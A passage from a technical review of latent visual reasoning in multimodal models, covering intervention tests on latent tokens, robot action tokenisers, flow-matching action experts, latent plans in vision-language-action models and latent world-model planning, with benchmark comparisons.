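MVH ("mesoscale visual hypotheses"), a method designed to give the vectors the best chance, derives 20 targets from each helper image. One is the average of all the image's patch vectors, nine are averages over the cells of a 3 by 3 grid, and ten represent patches relevant to the question. MVH's latent tokens collapsed less than usual, with an average cosine similarity across images of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet in the same analysis.

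MVH was also more accurate than the other methods. It averaged 67.8% across V*, the two HRBench sets and MME-RealWorld-Lite after supervised training, and 69.7% after reinforcement learning. ILVR, trained on the same supervised data, averaged 67.0%. When Guo and colleagues retrained Monet on MVH's reinforcement learning data, it scored 67.5%, almost the same as before. Ordinary fine-tuning without latent tokens averaged 65.8%, and 66.9% with reinforcement learning, two to three points below MVH. However, the figures for ordinary fine-tuning come from earlier work, and the reinforcement learning data differed.

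They ran four tests on two versions each of MVH, ILVR and Monet:

- Replacing the vectors with zeros, noise or fixed values changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points.
- Removing the image and supplying the latent tokens that MVH had produced with the image present raised accuracy on V* from 22.8% to 27.6%, against 84.5% with the image. That closes 7.8% of the gap. With only 58 questions, the 95% interval runs from −15% to 29%.
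- Swapping in real latent tokens from another question led the model to give that question's answer in only 5.3 to 12.7% of cases.
- Keeping the two markers and deleting everything between them preserved most of the questions that the latent tokens had gained.

Guo and colleagues compare the swap result with a guessing rate of 25%, which isn't quite the right standard. The image stays visible, so the model usually still gives the right answer. A model that is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options would give the other question's answer about 10% of the time by coincidence. The observed rates are close to that, so the swapped vectors carried over almost nothing from the other question.

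The last test counts individual questions, which avoids the problem that gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Let $S_{\text{full}}$ be the questions a model solves with latent tokens, $S_{\text{none}}$ those it solves without latent tokens or markers, and $S_{\text{markers}}$ those it solves with the markers alone. The share of gained questions that survive is

$$\frac{|S_{\text{markers}} \cap (S_{\text{full}} \setminus S_{\text{none}})|}{|S_{\text{full}} \setminus S_{\text{none}}|}$$

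This share was 78 to 100% for MVH and ILVR, depending on the version and benchmark. For Monet, the markers preserved 45 to 90% before reinforcement learning and about 61% on the two HRBench sets afterwards, though each of those sets had fewer than 30 gained questions. Monet's vectors may therefore matter for some questions.

"Gained" here means relative to the same network with its markers forbidden, a condition absent from its training. A model trained without latent tokens might solve many of these questions anyway. The test shows that the markers can replace the whole latent stretch, but not that the stretch adds anything over ordinary training.

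The markers act more like a switch than a store of information. Setting their embeddings to zero lowered average accuracy by 58.5 points for MVH before reinforcement learning and by 65.1 points for ILVR's first version, mostly because the models kept producing latent stretches without finishing. Monet and ILVR's second version each lost two points or less. A large drop in accuracy can therefore come from damage to a control signal that carries no information about the image.

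MVH and ILVR also concentrated their attention on fewer parts of the image at latent positions than while answering. To test whether this helped, Guo and colleagues removed the latent tokens and imposed their attention pattern on the answer tokens, which recovered 36 to 47% of the gained questions. An equally narrow pattern aimed at random parts of the image recovered 33 to 42%, a difference within the margin of error. Narrower attention seems to help somewhat, but there is no good evidence that the latent tokens direct it to the right parts of the image.

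### What an unchanged score can prove

An unchanged score shows that the model can reach the same accuracy without the particular contents of its latent tokens, on those questions and with the image still available. The tokens may still contain useful information. If the image and the latent tokens both reveal the number of mugs, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer. The masked photographs in Viveiros and colleagues' experiment are informative because the model can no longer get the same information from the image.

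A null result also doesn't show that latent training was useless, since the alignment loss may have improved the network itself. The latent positions may provide computation whatever values they start with, because each layer can still gather information from the image at those positions. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar markers alone lowered accuracy, and putting latent tokens between them restored much of what was lost.

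Small effects are also hard to detect. If 10% of answers on V* switched between right and wrong, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 4.5 points, larger than most of the gains claimed for latent tokens. Monet's three-question lead on V* is well within that margin, so the test couldn't show whether its vectors were responsible. Viveiros and colleagues found no significant dependence in any of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but the six tests on V* and the six on BLINK had little statistical power. The six on Visual-CoT, with 3,000 questions each, are much stronger evidence. The criterion for dependence also required a model's own latent tokens to beat all four replacements. The best of four noisy scores will often match the original by luck, which slightly biases the test towards finding no dependence.

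A drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, as the zeros and damaged markers show. The most convincing evidence that answers depend on latent tokens would come from keeping the question the same, swapping in latent tokens from a different image, and finding that the answer changes to the correct one for that image.

### Optimising latent tokens for each question

In *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that current models bypass their latent tokens but argue that the tokens contain useful information. They took latent tokens from successive stages of a model's training and inserted them into the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The original model's accuracy rose steadily when it was given tokens from later stages, while the accuracy of the model being trained fluctuated.

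They attribute this to a conflict between two training losses that update the same weights. The alignment loss trains the latent tokens to carry visual content, but the model can reduce the loss on the answer text more easily by reading the image directly. During training, attention shifted towards the image, and the latent tokens increasingly resembled a prediction of the end marker. Halving the weight of the text loss reduced this effect and improved accuracy. This explanation is compatible with the one about uninformative crops, since a crop makes it especially easy to read the image directly.

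Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the model's weights alone and adjust four latent tokens separately for each question. Five steps pull each token towards patches that the question attends to and away from irrelevant ones. Fifteen more steps try small random changes and favour those that increase the reward

$$R = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max(0,\; H_k - H_{k+1})$$

where $K$ is the number of latent tokens and $H_k$ is the entropy of the ten likeliest vocabulary items at the $k$-th one. The reward is high when the model's predictions become more certain from one latent token to the next, whether or not they are right.

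The table shows accuracy on MMVP and the change, in points, after each intervention.

| Method | Accuracy | Latent tokens removed | Strong noise | Swapped with another question's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR after reinforcement learning | 69.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Optimised latent tokens | 73.0 | −4.3 | −5.7 | −7.0 |

Removing the optimised tokens returned the model to its original 68.7%, as expected with unchanged weights, so the whole gain came from the inserted vectors. Swapped tokens pushed accuracy below that level, which means that their content could mislead the model. The effects are still modest. Out of MMVP's 300 questions, the optimised tokens gained 13 correct answers and the swap lost 21.

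The optimised tokens also scored nearly four points higher than the best of three step-by-step prompting methods (69.3%). But those methods weren't optimised for each question, and the comparison doesn't include a written chain of reasoning with the same extra computation. Most of the gain (3.3 points) came from the first five steps, which essentially copy features of relevant patches into the latent positions. This copying could help by highlighting part of the image, even if the vectors contain no reasoning.

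### Rewarding visual evidence

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* presents ReaLVR, a method that changes the reinforcement learning stage, and also tests LVR on edited images. The edits, such as changing the colour of a mug, changed the correct answer in 81 to 86% of image pairs, depending on the type of edit, but LVR changed its answer in only 6 to 13%. Its latent tokens also barely changed. Bypassing the latent tokens can't fully explain this, because a model reading the edited image directly should have detected the new colour, so LVR was missing the detail both in its latent tokens and in its direct reading of the image.

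Since ordinary reinforcement learning can't train latent tokens directly, ReaLVR adds a loss that increases the margin

$$g_t = \text{sim}(z_t, p^+) - \max_{p^-}\,\text{sim}(z_t, p^-)$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th latent token, $p^+$ is the average feature vector of the relevant region, each $p^-$ comes from an unrelated example, and sim is cosine similarity. The loss has more weight at positions that receive more attention from the correct answer than from the model's own wrong answers. This encourages dependence but doesn't enforce it, because the answer can still use the image.

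Replacing the eight latent tokens that the answer attended to most lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59 for ReaLVR and by four percentage points for LVR. So ReaLVR depends on its latent tokens more than LVR does, but it keeps most of its confidence in the correct answer when they are replaced. The latent tokens also contain little that resembles language. In a Gemma version, all 376 decoded latent tokens gave the first character of the end marker. A simple classifier could identify a question's BLINK task from the vectors 99.9% of the time, but the task is the type of question, not the content of the image.

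ReaLVR averaged 63.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for LVR after ordinary reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-VL-235B, by far the largest model in these studies, ReaLVR scored 81.9% on MMVP and 75.4% on BLINK, compared with 80.0% and 73.5% when the model answered directly. The main comparisons don't include a text model trained with the same marked regions, so the extra supervision could account for some or all of these gains.

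### Removing the other route to the answer

Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, remove the bypass by design. Their method, CVRR, runs the image and question through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The hidden states at the question's positions, $h_1$, already contain much of the image's content by then. A lightly retrained copy of layer 21 updates them three times while consulting the image's hidden states $v$, which stay fixed:

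$$h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_{t-1} + \beta\, f(h_{t-1}, v) \qquad t = 2, 3, 4$$

Here $f$ is the output of the retrained layer at the question's positions, and $\beta$ sets the size of each update. CVRR then deletes the image's hidden states, so the remaining layers have to produce the answer from $h_4$ and the question text.

The table shows each model version's scores as percentages. An MMVP pair consists of two similar images and counts as correct only if the model answers the same question correctly for both.

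| Version | V* | MMVP pairs | BLINK | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the same data, image available | 80.6 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
| CVRR | 81.2 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.7 |
| Best score of six other latent methods, image deleted | 39.8 | 2.7 | 38.8 | 33.1 |

CVRR beat ordinary fine-tuning by one question on V*, one pair on MMVP, and about two points each on BLINK and MME-RealWorld-Lite. Forcing the answer through vectors therefore did not lower scores relative to the same training without that restriction, but it raised them only slightly. VL-Rethinker, which reasons in text and was trained differently, scored about the same as CVRR on V* and MMVP and four points higher on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

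The other latent methods fell to roughly the accuracy of a model without the image, even though Park and colleagues retrained them under the same restriction. This probably has more to do with the hidden states they started from than with the quality of their reasoning. When CVRR started from hidden states computed without the image, its accuracy on V* was 37.2%, even though it could still use $v$ during the updates.

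Park and colleagues swapped $h_4$ with that of another example, and accuracy on V* fell from 81.2% to 14.0%. A large drop was inevitable because the answer had no other source of visual information, and the swap also replaced the question. The more revealing test used MMVP pairs, which have the same question but different images and answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7% when the state came from the other image. A model that answered for the other image with its usual accuracy would be right about the original exactly 26.7% of the time. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that an answer follows the visual content of a latent state.

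The updates also contribute to accuracy. When the model could not access the image during the updates, accuracy fell to 69.1% on V* and 18.0% on MMVP pairs. However, accuracy reached 78.5% and 50.7% with a single update, so there is little sign of a long chain of reasoning. CVRR's latent state is also larger than in the other methods, with one vector for every token of the question rather than a handful.

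### Answering without seeing the question

Even a model that depends on its latent tokens may not need their content. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests two systems that solve mathematics problems by learning from pictures of written solutions. Deleting or randomising the latent tokens in RoT, which uses continuous vectors, reduced its score from 43% to 1%. Yet RoT scored 42% with latent tokens from a different problem and 43% with a constant. DLR, which uses discrete codes, scored between 51% and 53% under all four interventions. A decoder could recover intermediate steps from DLR's codes, but the answer didn't depend on them.

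CALR trains latent tokens to satisfy both requirements. A separate reader first learns to produce the answer and the worked solution from the latent tokens alone. Wei and colleagues then freeze the reader and train the main model to generate latent tokens from which the reader can produce both. A frozen text-recognition model must also be able to turn the tokens back into the written solution. Since the reader never receives the question, it can only answer correctly if the latent tokens carry information about that particular problem.

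Wei and colleagues report that interventions and decoding confirm that CALR's answers rely on its latent tokens and that these tokens contain reasoning specific to each problem. With 32 latent tokens per problem, CALR solved 63.8% of a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 37.8% for RoT on the same base model. RoT is also a latent method, so the gain isn't evidence that vectors beat written reasoning. Training also rewards CALR's vectors for being convertible into a written solution, so they are more a compressed form of text than a way to represent what words can't express.

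## Robot trials with tokenised actions, continuous actions and latent plans

Robot control looks like a favourable case for vectors, because motor commands are already lists of numbers and a slow model can make the robot miss its target. Google's RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA produce commands as tokens by dividing the range of each number into bins, usually 256. For an arm with seven joints that takes 50 commands a second, the model must generate 7 × 50 = 350 tokens, one after another, for each second of movement. Rounding also limits precision. If a joint turns through 180 degrees, each bin covers 0.7 degrees, and an error of half a bin moves the tip of a 70-centimetre arm by about 4 millimetres.

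### Compressing movement into fewer tokens

At 50 commands a second, each joint has barely moved since the last command, so a model can predict most tokens correctly by copying the previous value, and it learns little from each one. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *FAST* by training a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they increased the number of values sampled per curve from 25 to 800, the error rose steeply until the model just repeated the first value. On real robots, models with binned actions made no progress in clearing a table at 20 commands a second or folding T-shirts at 50.

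FAST, their tokeniser, compresses a second of movement much as JPEG compresses a photograph. For each joint, a discrete cosine transform rewrites the $H$ successive values $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$ as weights on waves of increasing frequency $k$. The tokeniser then multiplies each weight by a constant $\gamma$ and rounds it. Up to scaling,

$$C_k = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} a_t \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi k}{H}\left(t+\tfrac12\right)\right] \qquad\qquad \bar C_k = \text{round}(\gamma\, C_k)$$

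The first weight alone can describe a joint that holds still, and a smooth swing takes only a few more, so most of the rounded weights are zero. Byte-pair encoding, the method that builds word pieces from letters, merges common runs of weights into single tokens. The weights for the slowest waves come first, so the model generates the overall shape of the movement before its details.

For a two-armed robot with 14 joints that receives 50 commands a second, binning uses 700 tokens per second of movement and FAST uses 53 on average. Pertsch and colleagues found that FAST used roughly 30 tokens per arm even when the command rate changed, so the seven-joint arm would need about 30 tokens instead of 350. With FAST, the same kind of model learned to clear the table and to fold T-shirts.

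Later tokenisers learn from data how to compress movements. *FASTer* (2025) rounds movements to codebook entries over several levels, as LongCat-Next does for images, and generates the codes in blocks to save time. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its codes so that neighbouring codes represent physically similar movements.

### Producing a whole chunk at once

A model can also output the numbers directly. π0, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, attaches a smaller network called an action expert to a VLM. The expert reads the VLM's hidden states through attention and produces a chunk, meaning a short sequence of commands, by flow matching. This method is closely related to the diffusion used in LatentLM. Training mixes the correct chunk $a$ with random noise $\omega$ in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the expert $f$ learns to predict the difference between the two:

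$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(\omega - a) - f(a^{\tau})\big\|^2$$

Suppose the correct value for one joint is 0.5 and the noise is −0.3, so the noise minus the correct value is −0.8. When the expert runs, it starts from the noise and takes ten steps, subtracting a tenth of the predicted difference each time. If its predictions are right, the value rises by 0.08 per step and reaches 0.5. All 350 numbers for the arm's next second of motion change together in those ten steps. As in LatentLM, the random starting noise keeps the output from being an average of several good options.

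On the same graphics card, π0 took about 100 milliseconds to produce a second of movement, while a version that used FAST tokens (π0-FAST) took about 750. At π0-FAST's speed per token, the 350 tokens needed for binning would take four or five seconds. The continuous format accounts for only part of π0's speed advantage, because π0 also generates actions with a smaller network. Its action expert has 300 million parameters and runs ten times, whereas π0-FAST runs a language model of 2 billion parameters once for each of its 30 to 60 tokens.

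Training was faster with tokenised actions. On the table-clearing data, π0-FAST reached high performance in a third of the training steps that π0 needed. A general-purpose version, trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, matched π0 even at folding laundry and took a fifth of the computing time to train. Pertsch and colleagues also found that π0-FAST followed everyday-language instructions, such as which object to pick up, more closely than π0, which often failed to follow them.

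### Tokens for learning and vectors for control

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute both results to what happens to the VLM during training. A new action expert starts with random weights, and the gradients it sends back disrupt what the VLM has already learned about images and language. Freezing the VLM doesn't help, because it has never learned what a robot needs, and a frozen version scored 0% at folding shirts.

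Their remedy, knowledge insulation, trains the VLM to predict FAST tokens while the action expert learns continuous action chunks from the VLM's hidden states, with the expert's gradients blocked from reaching the VLM. At run time the robot uses only the continuous output, which avoids the delay of generating tokens. The table compares the three designs on DROID and parts of LIBERO. DROID is a set of real tabletop tasks scored from 0 to 1, and LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated single-arm tasks scored by success rate in percent.

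| | π0 | π0-FAST | Knowledge insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM learns from | continuous chunks | tokens | tokens |
| Robot receives | continuous chunks | decoded tokens | continuous chunks |
| DROID | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| LIBERO, varied layouts | 96.8 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| LIBERO, varied goals | 95.8 | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 85.2 | 60.2 | 85.8 |

The DROID scores each have a margin of 0.09, which is too wide to distinguish the designs, and on LIBERO knowledge insulation is barely better than π0. Its gains are clearer in training speed and instruction following. On the table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level and followed instructions less well. π0-FAST followed them but took twice as long to clear the table. Knowledge insulation did much better than either when the robot had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen and put the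 right object inside. Even crude binned tokens, used only as a training signal, gave better results than continuous chunks alone, though worse than FAST.

So the best format for learning differed from the best format for moving the arm. This is a problem for any simple claim that vectors are the better medium, although these experiments concern a model's outputs and not its reasoning. They also give mixed evidence about a shared space. Letting the action expert's gradients into the VLM did harm, but adding ordinary image-and-text data to the training helped the robot handle objects absent from its robot data.

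Physical Intelligence has kept this combination in its 2026 model, π0.7, which pairs a language model of 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. OpenTau, an outside group that reimplemented the model, describes flow-matching output, FAST tokens for the VLM and blocked gradients. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 also produces continuous chunks by flow matching. Recent systems with public designs now usually use continuous output for control, and use tokens mostly in training.

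### Actions learned from unlabelled video

Robot recordings with commands attached are expensive, while videos of people handling objects are plentiful but contain no commands. LAPA, a method from 2024, fills the gap with latent actions, which are codes for what changed between two frames. An encoder $E$ sees a frame $o_t$ and a later frame $o_{t+k}$, and a decoder $D$ has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

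$$z_t = E(o_t,\, o_{t+k}) \qquad\qquad \hat o_{t+k} = D(o_t,\, z_t)$$

The code is too small to hold a picture, so it has to record the change between frames. If a hand slides a mug to the left, the most compact useful code means something like "move left". A VLM then learns to predict the code from the current frame and a written instruction. To control a real robot, LAPA fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of recordings with real commands and replaces the output layer for codes with one for commands.

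Camera shake and passers-by also change a frame, and a plain encoder will use part of its code to represent them. UniVLA, from 2025, works on the features of a pretrained image encoder instead of pixels and uses the written instruction to separate task-related changes from the rest. A small decoder, trained for each robot, translates the latent actions into that robot's commands, so several robots can share one set of latent actions.

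The latent actions in LAPA and UniVLA are discrete. Both methods round them to entries in a codebook, so the VLM predicts tokens. They are called latent only because the training data didn't label them. The methods' success is stronger evidence for learning from video than for using continuous vectors.

Training on real actions still helps where they are available. In *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), early training on tokens for real actions raised average success in simulation from 60.4% to 64.2%.

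### How researchers train a latent plan

An action expert decides how to move over the next second or so. A plan covers more, such as which object to pick up first and where the gripper should go. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a general form for robot models that hold the plan in vectors:

$$Z_t = R(o_t, s_t, \ell) \qquad\qquad \hat a = A(o_t, s_t, \ell, Z_t)$$

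Here $o_t$ is the camera image, $s_t$ the state of the robot's joints, $\ell$ the instruction, $Z_t$ the latent plan and $\hat a$ the next chunk of actions. Because $A$ also receives the image and the instruction, the robot can act without using $Z_t$. The same kind of latent bypass was possible in visual question answering.

Four systems from 2026 differ mainly in what teaches $Z_t$. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, start in January with a teacher model that writes its plans in text and learns by reinforcement. For each scene they take its best-rewarded plan $\tau^+$ and its worst $\tau^-$. A student model produces six latent tokens $z$, and a small language model, the verbaliser, tries to turn them back into text. Training minimises

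$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(\tau^+\mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{p(\tau^-\mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the verbaliser's probability without the latent tokens, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the latent tokens make the good plan likelier relative to the bad one. A second loss matches the student's hidden state to the teacher's at the point where the teacher gives its answer. Five further positions each predict a point on the gripper's path. The robot doesn't need the verbaliser at run time, though people can use it to inspect the plan.

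LaRA-VLA, which Bai and colleagues released in February and revised in November, follows Coconut more closely. The model first learns to write the current subtask, the position of the target object and the next motion. For "Place the potato inside the bowl", the subtask might be to carry the potato towards the bowl. Training then replaces these three texts with latent positions, one at a time. Throughout, the model also predicts the image vectors of the next camera frame. In the last stage, a flow-matching expert learns to turn the result into actions.

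*DualCoT-VLA* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, March 2026) uses 20 extra input positions. It trains 16 of them to reproduce the features of a model that estimates depth from photographs, and the other four so that a frozen language model can write the plan from them. The VLM fills all 20 in a single pass and sends them to the action expert, so, as in Mull-Tokens, they don't form a chain in which each vector feeds the next.

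These three systems all learn from written plans, so their latent plans are partly compressed text. The fourth system, from June, does not learn from written plans. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is too coarse for control, because a step such as "stack the yellow bowl" covers many chunks of movement and gives little information about the next one. Their model produces up to two vectors, called thoughts, for every 16 commands. An autoencoder compresses the thoughts into codes that follow a standard bell-curve distribution. A second copy of the model must then decode these codes and predict the right actions from them.

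Wu and colleagues regard this last step as a test of whether another model can use the thoughts, as another reader could use a written plan. The test is weak because the second copy is a slowly updated average of the first. It shows that the codes still work after small changes to the weights, but not that an independently trained robot could use them.

### Gains in speed

The table gives percentage success rates in simulation and the delay before the robot receives its next actions. SimplerEnv contains simulated versions of real robot scenes, and LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, positions, wording or goals of LIBERO tasks. A dash means the comparison doesn't exist.

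| System and test | No plan | Written plan | Latent plan | Delay, written | Delay, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-ThinkAct, three benchmarks | 64.7 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 5,674 ms | 805 ms |
| LaRA-VLA, SimplerEnv | 55.2 | 58.3 | 68.8 | 4,434 ms | 135 ms |
| DualCoT-VLA, LIBERO | 96.5 | – | 98.8 | 3,179 ms | 83 ms |
| Continuous Reasoning, LIBERO-PRO | 60.6 | – | 64.0 | – | – |

DualCoT-VLA gives the cleanest measurement of delay because Zhong and colleagues ran three versions with the same VLM and action expert on one graphics card. The version with no plan took 76 milliseconds. The latent plan added seven milliseconds, and the written plan added more than three seconds. The other two comparisons are less exact because Fast-ThinkAct's written-plan figure comes from ThinkAct, an earlier system of the same size, and LaRA-VLA has 4 billion parameters while the text-based system it is compared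 with has 7 billion.

The obvious alternative to a latent plan is a shorter written one. Huang and colleagues tested this with their text-writing teacher on questions about robot and household scenes. The teacher averaged 49.8 with full plans of about 250 tokens, 47.8 when reinforcement learning with a length penalty cut the plans to about 50 tokens, and 46.3 when its plans were cut off at six tokens. The student scored about 53 with six latent tokens. The teacher trained to be brief is a fair baseline, but the cut-off is a harsh one because the teacher had never learned to plan in six tokens. On these questions, a few vectors can evidently replace a few hundred tokens, as the capacity argument predicts.

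### Gains in success

The effect on success is much smaller. Fast-ThinkAct's headline comparison is with ThinkAct, which it beats by 6.6 points on LIBERO. Against its own text-writing teacher, the closest match, it gains one point on average across LIBERO, SimplerEnv and the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin2.0. The teacher, which plans in words, already had most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Without the two losses that transfer the teacher's plans, the latent version averaged 64.9%, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The gain therefore came almost entirely from what the latent positions learned from the teacher's text.

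LaRA-VLA has the largest apparent advantage over written plans, at ten percentage points. Part of this advantage comes from predicting the next camera frame, which the text version didn't do. When only the text was converted to latent form, the success rate was 64.6%, six points above written plans. Each figure is based on 96 trials, so the six-point difference amounts to six trials, and its 95% margin of error is about 14 points.

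Bai and colleagues also trained the full system and then removed its latent plan at run time. The success rate fell from 68.7% to 61.4%, still six points above the model that had never learned to plan. If those figures are right, nearly half of the gain came from better training of the network and didn't require a plan at run time. But the results for single tasks are noisy. When placing a carrot, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of trials without the plan and 62.5% with it.

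Zhong and colleagues' results are firmer, with 500 trials for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The depth positions alone raised average success from 96.5% to 97.9%, the positions trained on written plans alone raised it to 97.4%, and the two together raised it to 98.8%. On the long tasks, success rose from 92.0% to 98.2%. They built a version with written plans to measure its delay but didn't report its success rate, so the results show that latent planning beats no planning, but not whether it beats written planning.

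LIBERO also leaves little room for a plan to raise scores. OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1% without planning, and DeepThinkVLA scores 97.0% with written plans. Fast-ThinkAct scores 89.7%. Differences in the base model and action expert matter more on this benchmark than the format of the plan.

LIBERO-PRO is harder because a robot that has memorised a movement will fail when the object is somewhere else. Compared with π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, Wu and colleagues' full system raised success from 26.8% to 39.3% on changed positions and from 24.8% to 37.1% on changed goals. Their version without thoughts had already reached 32.5% and 28.6% because of other changes in how the model generates actions, so the thoughts account for 6.8 and 8.5 points of the gains. Without the autoencoder, adding thoughts lowered overall success from 60.6% to 59.2%. As with Fast-ThinkAct, adding vectors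 helped only when training gave them a suitable structure.

Reusing latent plans may also improve performance. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows* reuses the latent computation from successful attempts, which most systems discard after each chunk, and gains 1.7 points on one benchmark and 4.1 on another.

### Trials on real robots

Success in simulation doesn't always carry over to a physical robot, and Fast-ThinkAct's control tests were all simulated. Bai and colleagues tested LaRA-VLA on a wheeled two-armed robot, with 12 trials of each of four tasks, such as sorting fruit into a basket. LaRA-VLA completed 27 of the 48 trials and GR00T N1.5 completed 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They report a much larger lead over a version with written plans, but that version also lacked the action expert and the prediction of the next frame, so the comparison doesn't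 show how much the plan's format mattered. Zhong and colleagues ran 25 trials of each of three tasks and report higher success than GR00T N1.6 and OpenVLA-OFT, neither of which writes out a plan.

Wu and colleagues have the strongest physical results. They used a two-armed robot for table tasks and a mobile robot for fetching and rearranging objects. Their abstract reports gains of 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5. These are relative increases in the share of subtasks completed, which rose from 49% to 69% on the first robot and from 59% to 75% on the second. Whole tasks are a stricter measure, and on the two-armed robot the new system completed 18 of 40 while π0.5 completed 7 from the same starting positions. This is good evidence that the complete system works better, but the team ran ablations only in simulation, and the physical trials included no version that wrote its plan in words.

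In one trial, someone threw the target pair of socks from the left side of the table to the right while the robot was reaching for it. The thoughts shifted from the pattern typical of a left-hand target to that of a right-hand one. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot revised its plan. The shift fits that interpretation, but almost any hidden state computed from the camera image would change when the socks moved.

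Latent plans can also make a robot too dependent on its training scenes. *More Than Picturing the Future* (2026) found that a latent-reasoning model succeeded in 6.7% of real trials after the scene changed, compared with 37.5% for a method that adds latent tokens for the stages of the task and for motion. The paper attributes the low success rate to latent tokens that encode how the training scenes looked. A description in words, such as "pick up the mug", would stay the same if the lighting changed.

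### Robots that plan in words

The most capable commercial systems still plan in language. Gemini Robotics 1.5 generates its reasoning as text before it acts (Google DeepMind, 2025). When asked to sort laundry by colour, it reasons that white clothes go in the white bin, then that the red sweater goes in the black one, and then that it should move the sweater closer to pick it up more easily. Part of this reasoning is about the motion itself, for which Wu and colleagues consider language poorly suited.

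Its successor, released in July 2026, divides the work between two models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a planner that takes text, images, video and audio and outputs only text. The planner sends its plan to a VLA that produces the motor commands, according to SiliconANGLE, and the system can handle chores that last several minutes and involve hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Google DeepMind (2026) says its robots still need to move faster, but doesn't attribute this to planning in text.

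Dividing the work also weakens the argument that written plans cause too much delay. If a robot spends 3.2 seconds writing a plan before every second of movement, it stands still for three quarters of the time. If it writes a plan once for each 30-second subtask, it waits for about a tenth of the time, and it needn't wait at all if the planner works while the arm is moving. Wu and colleagues complain that one written step covers many chunks of movement, but this is also why writing it adds so little delay. Latent plans still have an advantage when the plan must change several times a second, for example when someone moves the object the robot is reaching for.

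Google's robots show that text plans are good enough for long chores. Whether vectors would be better is unknown, because Google hasn't published a comparison between Gemini Robotics and a version that passes vectors from the planner to the VLA. Research on plans that combine text and images suggests that text alone leaves out useful information. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) alternates written reasoning with predicted images, and reports consistent gains over either kind alone in simulation and on real robots, though the method adds delay. π0.7 also receives its subtasks in ordinary language along with generated pictures of the intended results. If the subtask is to put a mug in the sink, for example, the picture shows where in the sink the mug should end up.

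## Planning experiments with latent world models

The robot models described so far learn to output good movements. A robot can also test candidate movements in a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, and carry out the movement with the best predicted result. A latent world model predicts the future scene as a vector, without generating a picture or description.

### Searching for actions

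Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a typical procedure:

1. An encoder $E$ turns the current camera image $o_0$ and a picture of the goal $o_g$ into vectors.
2. The planner draws many random sequences of actions.
3. A predictor $P$ computes the vector that each sequence would lead to, one action at a time.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its final vector and the goal's vector.
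5. The planner keeps the best few sequences, draws new ones close to them and returns to step 3.
6. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes a new image and starts again.

For a plan of $H$ actions, the search looks for

$$a^*_{0:H-1} = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \big\|\hat z_H - E(o_g)\big\|^2 \qquad\text{where}\quad \hat z_0 = E(o_0),\;\; \hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

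Suppose each vector has only two numbers, which give a mug's position on a table, and each action adds to them. The mug is at (0, 0), the goal picture shows it at (2, 1), and the planner samples four plans of two actions each.

| Plan | First action | Second action | Predicted result | Squared distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 |
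| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 5 |
| D | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 5 |

The planner keeps A and B and averages them. The average plan, (1, 0.5) followed by (0.5, 0.5), leads to (1.5, 1), which has a squared distance of only 0.25. In the next round, the planner draws new plans around this average. If the mug slides too far when the robot pushes it, the next camera image shows the error and the planner starts from the mug's true position.

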